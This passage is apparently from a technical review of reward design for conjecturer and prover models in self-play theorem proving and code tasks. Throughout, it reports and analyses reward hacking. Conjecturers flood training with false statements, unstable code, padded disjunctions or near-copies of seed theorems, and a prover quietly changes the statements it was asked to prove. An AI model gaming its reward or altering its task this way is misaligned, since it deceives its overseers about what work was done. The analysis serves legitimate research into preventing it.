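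More attempts would help, but they take a lot of compute. To have a 95% chance of proving a statement with p = 0.02 at least once, the prover needs 149 attempts. For the 3.6 million conjectures in the Lean run, that would have meant about 536 million attempts, more than twice as many as the run used for conjectures and dataset statements combined. At p = 0.001, the prover would need about 3,000 attempts per statement.

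Statements that earn no reward become less likely to be generated, because rewarded statements take probability away from them. Suppose a conjecturer initially chooses equally often among three families of statements: moderately hard theorems with p = 0.12, very hard theorems with p = 0.005, and falsehoods. Suppose also that each round multiplies a family's weight by 1 plus its chance of passing the solve-rate test. After ten rounds, the moderately hard theorems make up 99.4% of the output, the very hard theorems 0.4% and the falsehoods 0.1%. The conjecturer has learned to avoid very hard theorems almost as thoroughly as falsehoods.

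### Whether the boundary moves

Rewarding only proved statements strongly encourages the conjecturer to stay within what the current prover can prove. A statement that needs a technique the prover lacks gets no reward, however important it is, while a small variation on a proved theorem may get the full reward.

The reply is that the prover's limits change as it trains on theorems it has only just managed to prove, which should bring slightly harder ones within reach. If its solve rate on a theorem rises from 0.02 to 0.1, the chance that 32 attempts all fail drops from 52% to 3%. The solve rate on false statements stays at zero throughout. On this view, the strict rule only delays the reward for a hard theorem.

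STP makes it awkward to retry a failed conjecture, because each round's attempts go to new conjectures and to the dataset's unproved statements. The conjecturer has to propose the failed conjecture again before the stronger prover can try it, and by then training may have made it less likely to do so. In contrast, the prover tries an unproved dataset statement again in every round, for up to 1,536 attempts over the 48 rounds of the Lean run. Even if its solve rate stayed at 0.001 per attempt, the prover would have about a 22% chance of never proving such a statement, compared with 97% for a conjecture that gets a single round.

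The best evidence that the boundary moves comes from Bailey and colleagues, who trained for longer. They started with a fixed set of 5,000 problems, and a language model removed about a third as impossible to prove because of translation errors, leaving 3,323. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to solve 1,346 of these in 4 million attempted proofs. Their self-play system solved almost 10% of those in 8 million. This comparison is biased towards self-play, which had twice as many attempts on problems selected because the other method had failed. But self-play was also ahead throughout training on the full set, and curves fitted to the two runs predict that its eventual solve rate would be 7% higher.

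The prover also trained on more of the problems written for a particular target as it came closer to solving that target. We would expect this if those problems were useful stepping stones, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prover improving for other reasons would also start to solve more problems near its next target.

The conjecturer has to keep learning as the prover improves. When Bailey and colleagues stopped training the conjecturer, the prover soon mastered the kinds of problem it produced, and fewer of them were useful. They also tried a different training method for the prover, which quickly made its proofs less varied. The prover then solved most problems either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward for such problems, so it stopped learning, and the system did no better than the same prover trained without a conjecturer.

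These experiments show progress towards problems that people had already chosen, most of them between school and undergraduate level. They do not show that a conjecturer can reach any given theorem in small steps. A theorem may have no neighbours that are easy enough to prove, or only neighbours that the conjecturer seldom proposes.

### A theory in which every statement is true

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, study when small steps are enough. They treat mathematics as a graph whose vertices are theorems and whose edges join theorems of similar difficulty. Let q be a fixed solve rate at which the prover counts as knowing a theorem. The main assumptions are:

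- The program starts with a collection of theorems and their proofs.
- A prover that trains on theorems with known proofs reaches a solve rate of at least q on all but a fraction ε of them, with high probability.
- No prover's solve rates on two neighbouring theorems differ by more than q/2.
- A program can list the neighbours of any theorem.
- The graph is infinite and connected, each theorem has finitely many neighbours, and every finite set of theorems has many edges leading out of it.

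For a conjecturer that picks neighbours with equal probability, the last assumption sets a minimum number of edges leaving any finite set of theorems. For some fixed κ, this number must be at least 1/κ times the sum of the neighbour counts of the theorems in the set.

In each round, the prover trains on the current theorems, and the conjecturer moves from each of them to a random neighbour. The system keeps the neighbour if the prover's solve rate on it is at least q/2, and records a proof. If the prover knows a theorem, the assumption about neighbours guarantees that every neighbour passes this test. Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover knows after t rounds is, with high probability, at least a constant times

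((1 − ε)/(1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t).

The number of theorems the prover knows grows exponentially when ε is less than 1/(2κ²). The proof tracks how widely the training theorems spread across the graph. Each random step spreads them out, because every finite set has many edges leading out of it, while discarding the neighbours that fail the test can concentrate them again. If the spreading outweighs the concentration, a prover that succeeds on most of the distribution must know a rapidly growing number of theorems.

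Suppose the graph is an infinite tree in which every theorem has three neighbours. A connected set of n theorems has n + 2 edges leading out of it, and its theorems have 3n neighbours in total, so κ = 3 works. The training error ε must then be below 1/18, or about 5.6%. If ε is 1%, the guaranteed number of theorems grows by about 10% per round and doubles roughly every seven rounds.

Other graphs fail the condition. In a long chain of theorems, only two edges lead out of any stretch, however long it is. Chen and Li illustrate their definition of neighbours with statements that a given element of a finite cyclic group is some power of a generator g. Multiplying the element by g or by the inverse of g gives a neighbouring statement. These statements form a closed ring, which meets the assumption about difficulty but not the one about exits. Nobody has shown that the theorems a real conjecturer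 would propose have enough exits.

The vertices of the graph are all theorems, so the conjecturer cannot propose a false statement. Simply adding false statements as vertices would violate the theory's assumptions. Every prover has a solve rate of 0 on a false statement, so if it knows a neighbouring theorem, its solve rates on the two differ by at least q, and the assumptions allow only q/2. False statements would have to be disconnected from everything the prover can learn, so the program would have to tell true statements from false ones to list a theorem's neighbours. This is possible when changes preserve truth by construction, as in the cyclic group, but a language model writing a new inequality cannot guarantee that it is true.

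One could instead let the conjecturer propose false statements and rely on the test to discard them. The argument about spreading still works, but every discarded statement counts against growth. If the system discards a share d of all proposals, the bound becomes a constant times

((1 − d)/(1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t),

where κ now describes the graph with false statements included. Growth is guaranteed only if d is less than 1/(2κ²). Since κ cannot be below 1 (all of a single theorem's edges lead out of it), d must be less than one half even in the best case, and less than 5.6% if the larger graph is like the tree. In the Isabelle run, up to 53% of STP's conjectures went unproved. STP still improved, which is no contradiction, since the theorem gives a sufficient condition for growth rather than a necessary one.

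A different algorithm could keep drawing neighbours of the same theorem until the prover proved one. False statements would then only use up attempts, provided that the true statements alone formed a graph with enough exits. The prover could recognise true neighbours quickly, because the theory also assumes that none are very hard. With q = 0.5, for example, every neighbour of a known theorem has a solve rate of at least 0.25, so 32 attempts would all fail at most about 0.01% of the time. The exponential growth result therefore covers neither false statements nor theorems far beyond the prover, the two cases in which the strict rule gives zero reward.

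Chen and Li also point out that a prover could know many theorems without much variety, such as a series of increasingly complicated arithmetic problems. They measure variety by counting the theorems within τ steps of at least one the prover knows, where τ is a small number. To encourage variety, they use a second measure, which is how widely a τ-step random walk spreads when it starts from the training theorems. Suppose there are 1,000 theorems in ten separate clusters of 100, and τ is long enough for a walk to spread evenly over its cluster. The second measure is 0.1 if all the training theorems come from one cluster, and reaches its maximum of 1 if they come equally from all ten. When the prover knows all the training theorems, these values guarantee that at least 100 and 1,000 theorems, respectively, are within τ steps of one it knows.

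Their improved conjecturer chooses among neighbours to maximise this measure, which favours steps into other clusters. For one family of graphs, made of tightly connected clusters of M theorems with r links from each theorem to other clusters, they prove that this reduces the number of steps needed to guarantee near-maximal variety by a factor of order M/r². But the measure weights all theorems equally, so a cluster of arithmetic identities counts as much as an equally large cluster of deep results.

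Chen and Li's conjecturer also does not adapt to the current prover, a limitation they acknowledge. Their test sets a minimum solve rate but no maximum, so the system keeps theorems that the prover proves every time. STP discards such theorems because it limits the solve rate to at most 1/4, which makes the reward depend on difficulty as well as proof.

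## Paying for difficulty

The Self-play Theorem Prover drops conjectures that are too easy, but within its limits a harder conjecture earns no more than an easier one. A difficulty reward does pay more for the harder one. In the simplest version, a statement with solve rate p earns

1 − p.

A theorem that the prover proves in nine attempts out of ten earns 0.1, and one that it proves once in ten earns 0.9. A false statement has a solve rate of 0, so it earns the maximum reward of 1. Extra attempts would not help, because a false statement earns 1 even when the designers know its solve rate exactly.

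Suppose a conjecturer starts by choosing equally often among easy theorems with p = 0.9, moderately hard theorems with p = 0.12, and falsehoods, and that each round multiplies a family's weight by 1 plus its average reward. After ten rounds, easy theorems have almost vanished, as the designers intended, but 65% of the output is false. After 50 rounds, 96% is false, because falsehoods earn a reward of 1 in every round and moderately hard theorems earn 0.88. A real conjecturer would probably reach this point sooner, because it can use almost any wrong equation as a falsehood but needs skill to find a theorem at the edge of the prover's ability.

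Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) used this rule for a coding task in *Survive or Collapse*. One program writes short pieces of Python, a solver predicts what each piece prints, and the writer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight attempts. The counterpart of a false statement is code with no stable output, such as code that prints a set whose order changes from run to run. The solver can't reliably predict the output, so the task looks difficult. When Pu and colleagues admitted every readable task to the training pool, these unstable tasks filled it, and the solver's test accuracy fell from 14% to 0.2%. When they admitted only code that ran successfully and printed the same output twice, accuracy rose to 71%.

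They conclude that the filter, rather than the reward, determines whether training stays stable. On the Python task, every reward they tried worked with the filter and none worked without it. Running code twice takes little compute, but theorem proving has no comparable test, since the general way to establish that a statement is true is to prove it. Training a prover only on checked proofs already filters its data. The conjecturer's reward still matters because it determines how many statements pass the filter.

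### Unsolvable mazes

This problem arose earlier in unsupervised environment design, where one program builds practice levels, such as mazes, and another, the player, learns to solve them. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) found that a designer program rewarded for the player's failure builds mazes whose goal the player cannot reach. In another test, the designer program pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers limited the program's strength at first. Once it reached full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

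Their method, PAIRED, adds a second player that is allied with the designer program. The designer's reward is the regret, which PAIRED estimates as the second player's best score minus the first player's average score. Suppose a solved maze scores 1. On an impossible maze, both players score 0, so the regret is 0. If the second player solves a maze that the first player solves in 20% of its attempts, the regret is 0.8. When faster solutions score higher, the designer gets the largest reward for the easiest maze that the first player fails, so the mazes become harder gradually as that player improves.

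Dennis and colleagues then tested the trained players on mazes that people had designed. Players trained with PAIRED solved one difficult labyrinth in 40% of trials and another maze in 18%. Players trained against a designer program that was rewarded for the player's failures solved the same mazes in 10% and 0% of trials.

A conjecturer could also use regret as its reward, with a second, stronger prover in place of the second player. It would get no reward for a false statement or for a theorem too hard for both provers, because both would fail. Regret would therefore reward difficulty only when an available prover can already overcome it.

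Regret has other faults as a training signal. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that computing exact regret requires the best possible policy for each level, which is rarely available, and that a level with high regret may still teach the player little. For example, if the player can't see which of two corridors leads to the goal, it will sometimes choose wrongly no matter how long it trains, so its regret never falls to zero. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that the designer program can end up producing only levels whose regret cannot fall any further. Learning then stalls, even if the player could still improve on other levels.

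A common alternative is learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the player's success rate. It is 0 for levels that the player always or never solves and highest for levels it solves half the time. It needs no second player, but estimating p takes many attempts. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) sought a score that needs less computation and still finds hard levels. Their score relies on the player's own estimates of how well it could do, which can be too high for an unsolvable level. Checking solvability exactly is often intractable, so they call a level "approximately unsolvable" if the player has never solved it, and set its score to zero. Designers of theorem provers have adopted the same fix.

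### GAR's reward for harder statements

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *GAR*, trained a conjecturer and a prover against each other. Their conjecturer, the statement fuser, reads two problems in ordinary language from a collection of 793,243 and combines their main ideas into a harder one. A second model translates the result into Lean, and the compiler removes statements with grammatical errors. The prover then writes 16 proofs. Let p be the share that pass the checker, and m the share in which the prover changed the statement it was supposed to prove. The fuser earns

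(1 − p)(1 − m) if p > 0, and 0 if p = 0.

If two of the 16 proofs pass and four change the statement, the reward is 0.875 × 0.75, or about 0.66.

The fuser is also instructed to make sure the new problem is solvable, but only the zero reward at p = 0 enforces this. Wang and colleagues note that a solve rate of 0 can mean the statement is either too difficult or unsolvable, and they treat both cases alike. The prover doesn't train on these statements either, or on those it proves more than half the time.

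The factor 1 − m penalizes the prover's changes to the statement it was given. Provers that reason at length learn to correct their own mistakes, and sometimes they also change the statement into an easier one. The checker counts such proofs as wrong. When the researchers removed the penalty from the rewards of both models, the share of statements that the prover changed at least once in 16 attempts rose from 43% to 74% in four steps. With the penalty, it stayed below 40%. The researchers preferred a penalty to a ban because they expected a ban to suppress useful self-correction as well.

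GAR raised one prover's solve rate on miniF2F from 77.9% to 80.3% and another's from 70.5% to 74.2%, with 32 attempts per problem. These gains are six and nine problems out of 244. Training only the stronger prover, with the fuser fixed, left that prover's score unchanged, and ordinary reinforcement learning on existing problems lowered it by one problem. The comparison favours training the fuser, but six problems is a small margin.

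Wang and colleagues also report that the fuser's statements became harder. The original prover's success rate on samples of 50 statements fell from 29% at the start to 8% four steps later. A growing share of false statements would also lower this rate, but the prover trained alongside the fuser still succeeded about 22% of the time at the end. Many of the later statements were therefore true and had become harder only for the original prover. We cannot tell from these rates whether the statements had become deeper or merely more complicated.

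### What the zero changes

The repaired reward is closely related to regret. If a proof scores 1 and a failure scores 0, a prover's best score minus its average score is 1 − p when at least one attempt succeeds, where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed, and 0 when none does. The repair therefore amounts to PAIRED with the prover also acting as the second player.

The zero also changes which theorems pay best. With K attempts, a statement whose true solve rate is p earns on average

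(1 − p) − (1 − p)^K.

The first term is the average of the unrepaired reward. The second term removes the reward of 1 that the statement would have received whenever all K attempts failed. The table leaves out other factors, such as GAR's penalty for changed statements.

| True solve rate p | 1 − p | Repaired, 8 attempts | Repaired, 16 attempts | Learnability p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false, or beyond the prover) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
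| 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The repaired reward is highest at a solve rate of about 26% with eight attempts, 17% with 16 and 11% with 32. More attempts push the conjecturer towards harder theorems but require more computation per statement. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) reduces this computation by replacing the attempts with a probe, a learned predictor that needs only one pass. When the probe gives a high score to a task that the solver then fails, the task becomes a negative example for the next probe.

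In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as (26 − 4) × 2 = 44. A computer can check every combination, so it can separate impossible puzzles from hard ones. In their 2026 student course report, *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, Allen and Stäblein trained a small model to write such puzzles. After about 400,000 examples, nearly all of its puzzles had the right format, but only about 20% had a solution.

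Allen and Stäblein could test exactly whether a puzzle was solvable, but this alone did not make the conjecturer useful in their self-play runs. They discarded the impossible puzzles and rewarded those of intermediate difficulty. With large updates, the conjecturer drifted to puzzles that the solver almost always solved. With small updates and a reward that peaked at a solve rate of 40%, its puzzles stayed too hard. It earned a reward in only 29% of training steps, partly because a programming error discarded the solvable puzzles whenever a batch contained fewer than eight of them. Fixing the error restored the reward, but the solver still got 46% of attempts right, compared with 55% for one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The test had only 50 problems, and each setting was run once.

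### A provable but pointless disjunction

Once false statements earn nothing, a conjecturer can still raise its reward by making easy theorems look hard. Take the theorem that n² + n is even for every whole number n. It holds because n² + n = n(n + 1), and one of two consecutive numbers is even. A competent prover proves it every time, so it earns nothing. Now consider this statement:

For every whole number n, at least one of the following is true: n² + n + 41 is prime, 2ⁿ − 1 is prime, n² + 1 is a perfect square, or n² + n is even.

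The statement is true because its last clause is always true. The other three clauses don't help with a general proof, since they all fail at n = 40, where n² + n + 41 is 41². But the first clause holds for every n from 0 to 39, so a prover that tests small cases could easily pursue it.

Suppose each attempt picks one of the four clauses at random and succeeds only if it picks the last. The solve rate falls from 1 to 1/4. With eight attempts, the average repaired reward rises from 0 to 0.65, although the new statement is weaker than the old one. The disjunction follows immediately from the fact that n² + n is even but does not imply it.

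When the prover makes eight attempts, the average reward in this model is highest with three useless clauses. It is 0.63 with either two or four. A fourth clause lowers the reward because it makes it more likely that every attempt fails. As the prover trains on these statements, it should get better at spotting the clause that matters. Its solve rate would then rise, and the conjecturer would need longer or better disguised lists. The prover would get better at searching disjunctions without learning any more about even numbers.

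The length filter in the Self-play Theorem Prover targets this kind of clutter, and Chen and Li designed their measure of variety partly in response to it. Giving zero reward at a solve rate of 0 does not affect the clutter, because these statements are all true and have proofs.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues found this fault in long training runs and designed Self-Guided Self-Play to prevent it. In each round, the conjecturer writes one simpler statement for every unsolved problem, or target, and the prover makes eight attempts at each target and each new statement. The conjecturer's reward is

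R = R_solve × R_guide.

The first factor, R_solve, is 0 if all eight attempts fail or if the solve rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 minus the measured solve rate, so it is at most 7/8.

The second factor comes from the Guide, a language-model judge that starts as a copy of the same model as the prover and the conjecturer. After a little training to get its output format right, it stays fixed. It rates a statement's relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has redundant hypotheses as 0 or 1. The score is

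R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of 0. If the complexity is 3 or 4, the score is 0 whatever the other ratings.

Suppose the prover succeeds in two of eight attempts, and the Guide rates relevance at 4, complexity at 1 and redundancy at 0. Then R_solve is 0.75, R_guide is 6, and their product is 4.5. The program then rescales the rewards within each batch to between 0 and 1. The disjunction about n² + n would receive a reward of 0, because the rubric assigns a complexity of 4 to any disjunction of three or more largely unrelated clauses.

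The 3,323 targets came from a collection of problems that software had translated into Lean. Before the language-model check described earlier, Bailey and colleagues had a prover make eight attempts at each statement and eight at its negation, and removed any statement it refuted. The language-model check kept uncertain cases, so some false targets may remain. For those targets, the conjecturer would be writing stepping stones towards statements that have no proof.

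The prover had 7 billion parameters. After 6.3 million attempted proofs, it had solved more of the targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters solved with four attempts per target. The smaller model had trained on these targets for many rounds, so the comparison shows how far the training went, not which model is the better prover in general.

### Training without the Guide

To test the Guide, Bailey and colleagues repeated the run without it, using R_solve as the whole reward. The conjecturer still received the unsolved targets. After about 4 million attempted proofs, it began to produce many more statements that the prover could train on. The share of its statements with a conclusion made of clauses joined by "or" rose to over 80%, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the targets' average length. With the Guide, both measures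 stayed close to those of the targets.

In one example, both conjecturers worked from the same unsolved target about the sides of a triangle. The conjecturer with the Guide wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, a case a proof of the target has to handle. The one without the Guide wrote a convoluted disjunction.

The extra training material did not help the prover solve more targets. The version with the Guide was ahead throughout training, and curves fitted to the two runs predict that solve rates would eventually level off at 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a difference of about 53 targets.

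That gap is weak evidence. Bailey and colleagues fitted the curve for their main run 100 times, each time to a random half of the data. The predicted ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%, so they advise caution about smaller differences. If both ceilings vary this much independently, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the gap. Refitting one run also leaves out the variation between training runs. The Guide's lead throughout training adds less support than it seems to, because each point on a cumulative curve includes all the earlier successes.

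The change in the statements is much too large for this kind of noise to explain. But the researchers wrote the Guide's rubric after a long test run, where they looked for flaws in the conjecturer's statements, and they instructed the Guide to mark those flaws down. The low share of disjunctions with the Guide therefore shows that the instruction worked, but is little evidence of whether the Guide would catch a kind of clutter nobody had noticed. Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, and suggest training it to recognise which statements lead to a solved target.

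The degenerate statements may have wasted effort, but they didn't cancel the benefit of the earlier, better ones, since the run without the Guide still beat ordinary reinforcement learning. The harm could grow in a longer run, as more of the training material becomes degenerate.

### Difficulty without a target, and a fixed conjecturer

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide and also stopped showing the conjecturer the targets, self-play lost its advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. They asked the conjecturer for a non-trivial theorem in a random area of mathematics, and R_solve was the only reward. When they removed only the Guide, the reward was the same but the conjecturer still saw the targets, and self-play did much better. Rewarding difficulty therefore helped only when something else tied the statements to the targets.

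A fixed conjecturer can't exploit the reward, because it never learns from it. In one experiment, a fixed conjecturer that saw the targets beat ordinary reinforcement learning. But the prover soon mastered the statements it could write, so the fixed conjecturer did worse than a trained one, even one trained on a flawed reward without the Guide.

### How a repetitive prover cuts off the reward

A difficulty reward also depends on how much the prover's attempts differ. Suppose one prover proves every theorem in a batch half the time, while a second always proves half the theorems and never proves the rest. Both have an average success rate of 50%. With the first prover, the reward for each theorem is about 0.5 under the repaired rule. With the second, the reward is 0 for every theorem, because 1 − 1 = 0 for those it always proves and the repair sets the reward to zero for those it never proves.

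This is why the conjecturer stopped learning in the run mentioned earlier, where the prover's proofs lost their variety. That run used CISPO, a training method that compares the attempts at a problem with one another. Eight nearly identical attempts give little more information than one. A solve rate of 0 could then also mean that the theorem could be proved in a slightly different way that the prover no longer tried.

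Bailey and colleagues prefer to train the prover on correct proofs of problems that it solves at most half the time. With this method, the prover's attempts stayed varied and the conjecturer kept learning. They think methods like CISPO could still work if the designers also rewarded variety or kept the prover close to its original model.

### Paying for where a statement moves the prover

Solve rates cannot distinguish a useful theorem from a useless one of equal difficulty, so some designers reward other properties. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) does this for generated optimisation problems. A standard solver checks that each problem has an optimal solution, and invalid problems receive zero reward. Valid problems receive more if their structure should be informative for training. This reward worked better than one based on solve rates. A theorem conjecturer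 has no such solver to check its statements.

*CompassPlay* (2026) instead estimates what the prover would learn from a statement. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) determines the direction of each step. Let g be the gradient for a statement with a checked proof, and g_ref the gradient for reference problems that represent what the designers want the model to learn. A small step of size η against g lowers the reference loss by approximately

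η (g · g_ref),

where the dot is the inner product of the two gradients. The inner product also rises when g is merely long, so the reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

r = (g · g_ref) / (|g| |g_ref|).

In a model with two parameters and g_ref = (1, 0), a statement with gradient (3, 4) has an inner product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6. A statement with gradient (2, 0) has an inner product of 2 and a cosine of 1. The cosine favours the second statement, whose training step goes entirely in the desired direction. In one pair of coding runs, the cosine reward raised final accuracy above that of the inner product by 2.3 percentage points on coding and 3.0 on mathematics.

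This reward should be low for the disjunction about n² + n if training on its proof mainly teaches the prover to choose among clauses. An unproved statement still gets no reward, because computing g requires a checked proof. The reward therefore cannot distinguish theorems that are too hard for the prover from false statements.

### What CompassPlay achieved

The coding experiments compared CompassPlay with Absolute Zero, a 2025 self-play system that rewards tasks the solver sometimes but not always solves by 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate. The reference problems were 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the task writer never saw. Over three runs of each method, CompassPlay averaged 58.4% on coding tests and 50.4% on mathematics tests, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for Absolute Zero.

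The coding gain is larger than the variation between runs. The mathematics gain is less certain because CompassPlay's three runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, slightly more than the gain itself. CompassPlay also used 32 worked solutions that the difficulty reward did not, and its runs averaged 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. When both methods were limited to 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay's lead shrank to about 1 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

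SOAR, a more direct approach, trains a copy of the solver on a group of tasks and rewards the resulting improvement on reference problems. CompassPlay reimplemented SOAR and ran it once. The run took 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, more than CompassPlay's own method took for 200, and gave all 64 tasks in a group the same reward.

For theorem proving, the researchers used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 targets but gave the conjecturer a target that the prover had already solved, called the seed. The seed's proof supplied the reference gradient. The conjecturer could score well by repeating the seed, because training on the same statement with a similar proof moves the prover's parameters in nearly the same direction. After 75 rounds, 96% of the statements eligible for the reward were near-copies of their seeds. In a sample from round 39, 77.5% were identical to their seeds except for the names of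 theorems and variables.

The researchers responded by multiplying the cosine by 1 − J, where J is the overlap between the symbols in the statement and those in its seed. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 then gets a reward of 0.095, while a new statement with a cosine of 0.3 and an overlap of 0.3 gets 0.21. The share of near-copies fell below 0.5%. Rewarding novelty alone also removed the copies, but averaged over rounds 15 to 115, the prover then solved eight fewer targets than with a plain difficulty reward, whereas with both factors it solved about 14 more.

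After 150 rounds, CompassPlay with the novelty factor had solved 2,031 targets, and the difficulty reward had solved 2,010. The novelty version reached 2,010 after 93 rounds, using 40% fewer GPU-hours (2,787 instead of 4,652). This reduction seems more impressive than the lead of 21 targets because progress is slow late in training, when a few extra targets can take many rounds. Each method was run only once on the Lean targets, so the lead of 0.6 percentage points could easily be chance. The estimated reduction in GPU-hours comes from the same two runs, so it is uncertain too.

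## What refuted statements and failed proofs can teach

The repaired difficulty reward gives nothing for a false statement. That can look wasteful, since mathematicians often learn from statements that fail. But the case for valuing false statements runs together three separate claims:

- Training on a false statement, or on a failed attempt to prove it, can improve the prover.
- A program that refutes a statement should earn a reward.
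- The conjecturer should earn a reward for having proposed the refuted statement.

Each claim could be true without the others. For instance, a prover could learn a lot from refuting randomly generated statements even if the generator received no reward for them.

### Relabelling a failed proof search

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, an early system that learns from failed searches. It starts with a randomly initialised language model and the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. The model both proposes statements and guides the proof search. In each of five rounds, it proposes 200 grammatical statements and searches for a proof of each, with a limit of 1,000 search steps.

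Minimo trains its conjecturer with difficulty labels instead of a numerical reward. It measures a proved statement's difficulty by the log-probability that the current model assigns to the proof. It labels the hardest tenth "hard", the easiest half "trivial" and the rest "easy", and trains the model to write statements that match a given label, so that the model can be prompted for hard ones.

In the first batches, Minimo proves only 10–20% of its statements. But a failed search still derives facts along the way, and relabelling turns these into training examples. Poesia and colleagues give the example of the false statement 2 + 1 = 0. Write s(n) for the number after n, so that 1 is s(0), and take the axioms n + 0 = n and n + s(m) = s(n + m). The search and the relabelling could then go as follows:

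1. The search starts with the goal 2 + 1 = 0.
2. The axiom for s(m), with n = 2 and m = 0, gives 2 + 1 = s(2 + 0).
3. The axiom for 0 gives 2 + 0 = 2.
4. Substitution gives 2 + 1 = s(2), which is 2 + 1 = 3.
5. The search uses up its budget without proving 2 + 1 = 0.
6. The program changes the goal to 2 + 1 = 3 and deletes any steps that the new proof doesn't need. It keeps the result only if the statement is new.

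The derivation now serves as a successful proof for training the search, and 2 + 1 = 3 becomes a training example for the conjecturer. Suppose the model gave the three steps of the derivation probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. The proof has probability 0.05 and log-probability about −3.0. If training later raises each step's probability to 0.9, the log-probability rises to about −0.3 and the statement counts as far easier.

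Poesia and colleagues ran Minimo with and without relabelling, using three random seeds in each area. Without relabelling, the theorems it proposed and proved became easy in all three areas and stayed easy, while with relabelling it kept finding harder ones. The researchers report this comparison only as curves, without a single figure for the gain. In the full system, the average proof of a proposed theorem in group theory grew from 2.67 steps to 5. Some of that growth came from clutter in the statements. Early statements included e = e, where e is the identity element, and the statement with the longest proof in the last round was "if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))".

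Every relabelled statement is true, so it did not matter that 2 + 1 = 0 is false. A search that ran out of time on a true statement would have produced the same kind of by-products. Minimo also treats refutable statements and unproved theorems alike, so it never identifies 2 + 1 = 0 as false. Its results therefore support the claim that failed searches are useful for training, which is weaker than the claim that false statements make good training data.

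### Generated questions with wrong answers

SOAR, which the CompassPlay researchers reimplemented, provides more direct evidence about false training data. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, start with two copies of a small language model. The teacher copy writes questions with answers, and the student copy trains on them by reinforcement learning. The teacher's reward is the student's improvement on a sample of hard problems. Nothing checks the answers, so a question with a wrong answer, which amounts to a false statement, can earn a reward.

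The original model had failed each of the hard problems in all 128 attempts. Adding the teacher's most useful questions to the training set helped the student solve more of the held-out problems. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts roughly doubled, rising by 9.3 percentage points. On a second collection, HARP, the share rose by 4.2 points.

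Sundaram and colleagues then checked a sample of the questions that had led to improvement. They judged 63% to be well-posed, but only 33% had correct answers. If an ill-posed question cannot have a correct answer, about 30% were well-posed but had wrong answers. They also trained teachers with the learnability reward, which favours questions that the student answers about half the time. Those teachers gave correct answers 55% of the time, yet their students did worse.

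The experiment shows that varied and relevant questions helped even though a large share of their answers were wrong. It does not show that the wrong answers themselves helped. The teachers with the learnability reward had also lost about 70% of the original model's diversity, which Sundaram and colleagues think is the likely reason for the worse results. And because the reward goes to a whole set of questions, a wrong answer can be rewarded along with good ones. A direct test would train students on the same questions with the answers corrected.

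The finding may not carry over to Lean. SOAR's student can earn a reward for matching a wrong answer, but a Lean prover can't prove a false statement, so it has no successful attempt to learn from unless it tries to prove the negation.

### AlphaProof's disproofs

In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained AlphaProof on about 80 million Lean statements, which a language model had translated from about 1 million problems. For each attempt, AlphaProof chose at random whether to try to prove the statement or disprove it. It then trained on the proofs and disproofs it found. Unlike Minimo, it discarded failed attempts instead of learning from them.

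In this system, a disproof is a proof of the negation, so refutation needs no special reward. The prover loses one point per tactic in either case, which favours short proofs and short disproofs equally.

Trying to both prove and disprove a statement wastes attempts, because those in the wrong direction cannot succeed. Suppose the prover succeeds in one out of ten attempts to prove a theorem. If it spends half of its attempts trying to disprove the theorem instead, the average chance of success per attempt falls from 10% to 5%, and the chance that eight attempts all fail rises from 43% to 66%.

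Hubert and colleagues kept mistranslated problems because the prover can still try to prove or disprove whatever the Lean version states. In one test, the translator got 60% of 50 olympiad problems right on a single attempt, so many of the 80 million statements probably differ from the originals. AlphaProof retries a theorem until it can prove it consistently, but it does not return to a statement it has disproved. This limits how much training time a trivial falsehood can take up.

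For the hardest problems, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, some by changing a hypothesis or the conclusion. AlphaProof then trained on proving or disproving the variants. This raised its solve rate on past International Mathematical Olympiad problems to 58.3%, from 43.7% with a long search and no extra training. The gain comes from the whole procedure, so it does not measure what the disproofs contributed.

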